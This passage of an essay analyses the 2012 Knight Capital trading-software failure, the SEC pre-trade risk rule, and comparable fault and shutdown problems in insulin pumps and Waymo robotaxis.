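| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of the router's eight servers and misses the eighth. The new code reuses the flag that once switched on Power Peg |
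| 1 August, 8.01 a.m. | An internal system begins to send staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
| 9.30 a.m. | The market opens. Seven servers work correctly, but on the eighth the flag starts Power Peg, which sends child orders without stopping |
| Over the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven good servers, so Power Peg starts there too |

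Knight's router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In control engineering terms, the fault had opened the loop, because the router kept acting without using the results of its actions. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian also had evidence of what was happening, but its software misread it.

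Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in one account when the market opened, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The company had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

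Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce real price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Waymo's first school bus repair seems to have been too narrow in much the same way.

### Limits before an order reaches the market

US rules already required brokers to guard against this. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that stop certain orders before they get there:

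- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, whether singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight had some limits, but they didn't stop the unwanted trading. It capped the price of many orders, but not of orders that had arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second.

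A limit on total exposure restricts how much damage a run of wrong orders can do, without anyone having to identify the wrong orders or approve each trade. This makes it a much better safeguard for a fast system than a person watching a screen.

Robotaxis have no single quantity like dollars at risk, but a company could set similar limits on particular events. For example, it could automatically take its whole fleet off freeways after the second entry into a closed freeway lane in a day. Such a rule might have kept several of Waymo's cars out of closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May 2026. It would work only if the company detected each entry promptly, whereas a broker's computers can count its orders exactly.

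Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). That was less than 3% of what the error had already cost the company. Robotaxi companies usually don't pay so directly for their mistakes, because illegally passing a school bus costs the operator almost nothing unless someone is hurt or a regulator steps in.

### What learning adds

Knight's router and Tandem's pumps had many of the problems in Waymo's record. A new version broke something that had worked, repairs were too narrow, and warnings were not acted on. One release could also put the same error into many devices. These problems can occur in software that doesn't learn. Even the school bus fault resembles Knight's, because in both cases new code triggered an old feature in the wrong circumstances.

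Machine learning mainly makes such faults harder to predict and explain. The SEC could trace Knight's loss to a reused flag, a counter that Knight had moved and a server that a technician had missed. It concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. A check that simple cannot show how a retrained neural network will drive. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap hardly applies to Knight, because the firm could have known what its code would do.

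### Pumps, trading and cars compared

| | Insulin pump | Trading system | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far one action can reach | One patient | Anyone trading the same shares | People in and around the car |
| Whether it can be undone | Partly, with sugar or more insulin | Usually, at a price | A wrong stop can be, an injury can't |
| How soon an error shows | Minutes to hours | Seconds, if someone is counting | At once in a crash, perhaps never in an illegal pass |
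| Who can stop the system | The patient, if awake and able | The broker | The company, or a regulator by restricting its permit |

Knight's trading errors affected the most people. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors paid more or less than they otherwise would have. A wrong insulin dose harms only the person wearing the pump, who is also the person most likely to notice it. A robotaxi may endanger a cyclist who never agreed to use it and cannot switch it off.

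Trading errors are easier to reverse than those of pumps or cars, but the Knight Capital case shows that a reversible action can still be ruinous if a system repeats it fast enough. A pump can't remove insulin it has delivered, so DBLG2 prompts the patient to eat carbohydrates when cutting the dose to zero would not prevent low blood sugar. A self-driving car has less time than a pump to correct a mistake, and some of the harm it causes is permanent.

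A pump's sensor will usually detect the effect of a wrong dose, and a broker's accounts will show an unwanted position, but a driving error that harms nobody may leave no similar evidence.

Stopping an automated system is safest when something simpler can take over. Tandem's users could turn off Control-IQ+ and still receive their preset doses. Knight could have disconnected its router, though this would have delayed customers' orders. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it has to find somewhere safe to stop, and the company then has to get it moving again or send someone to collect it.
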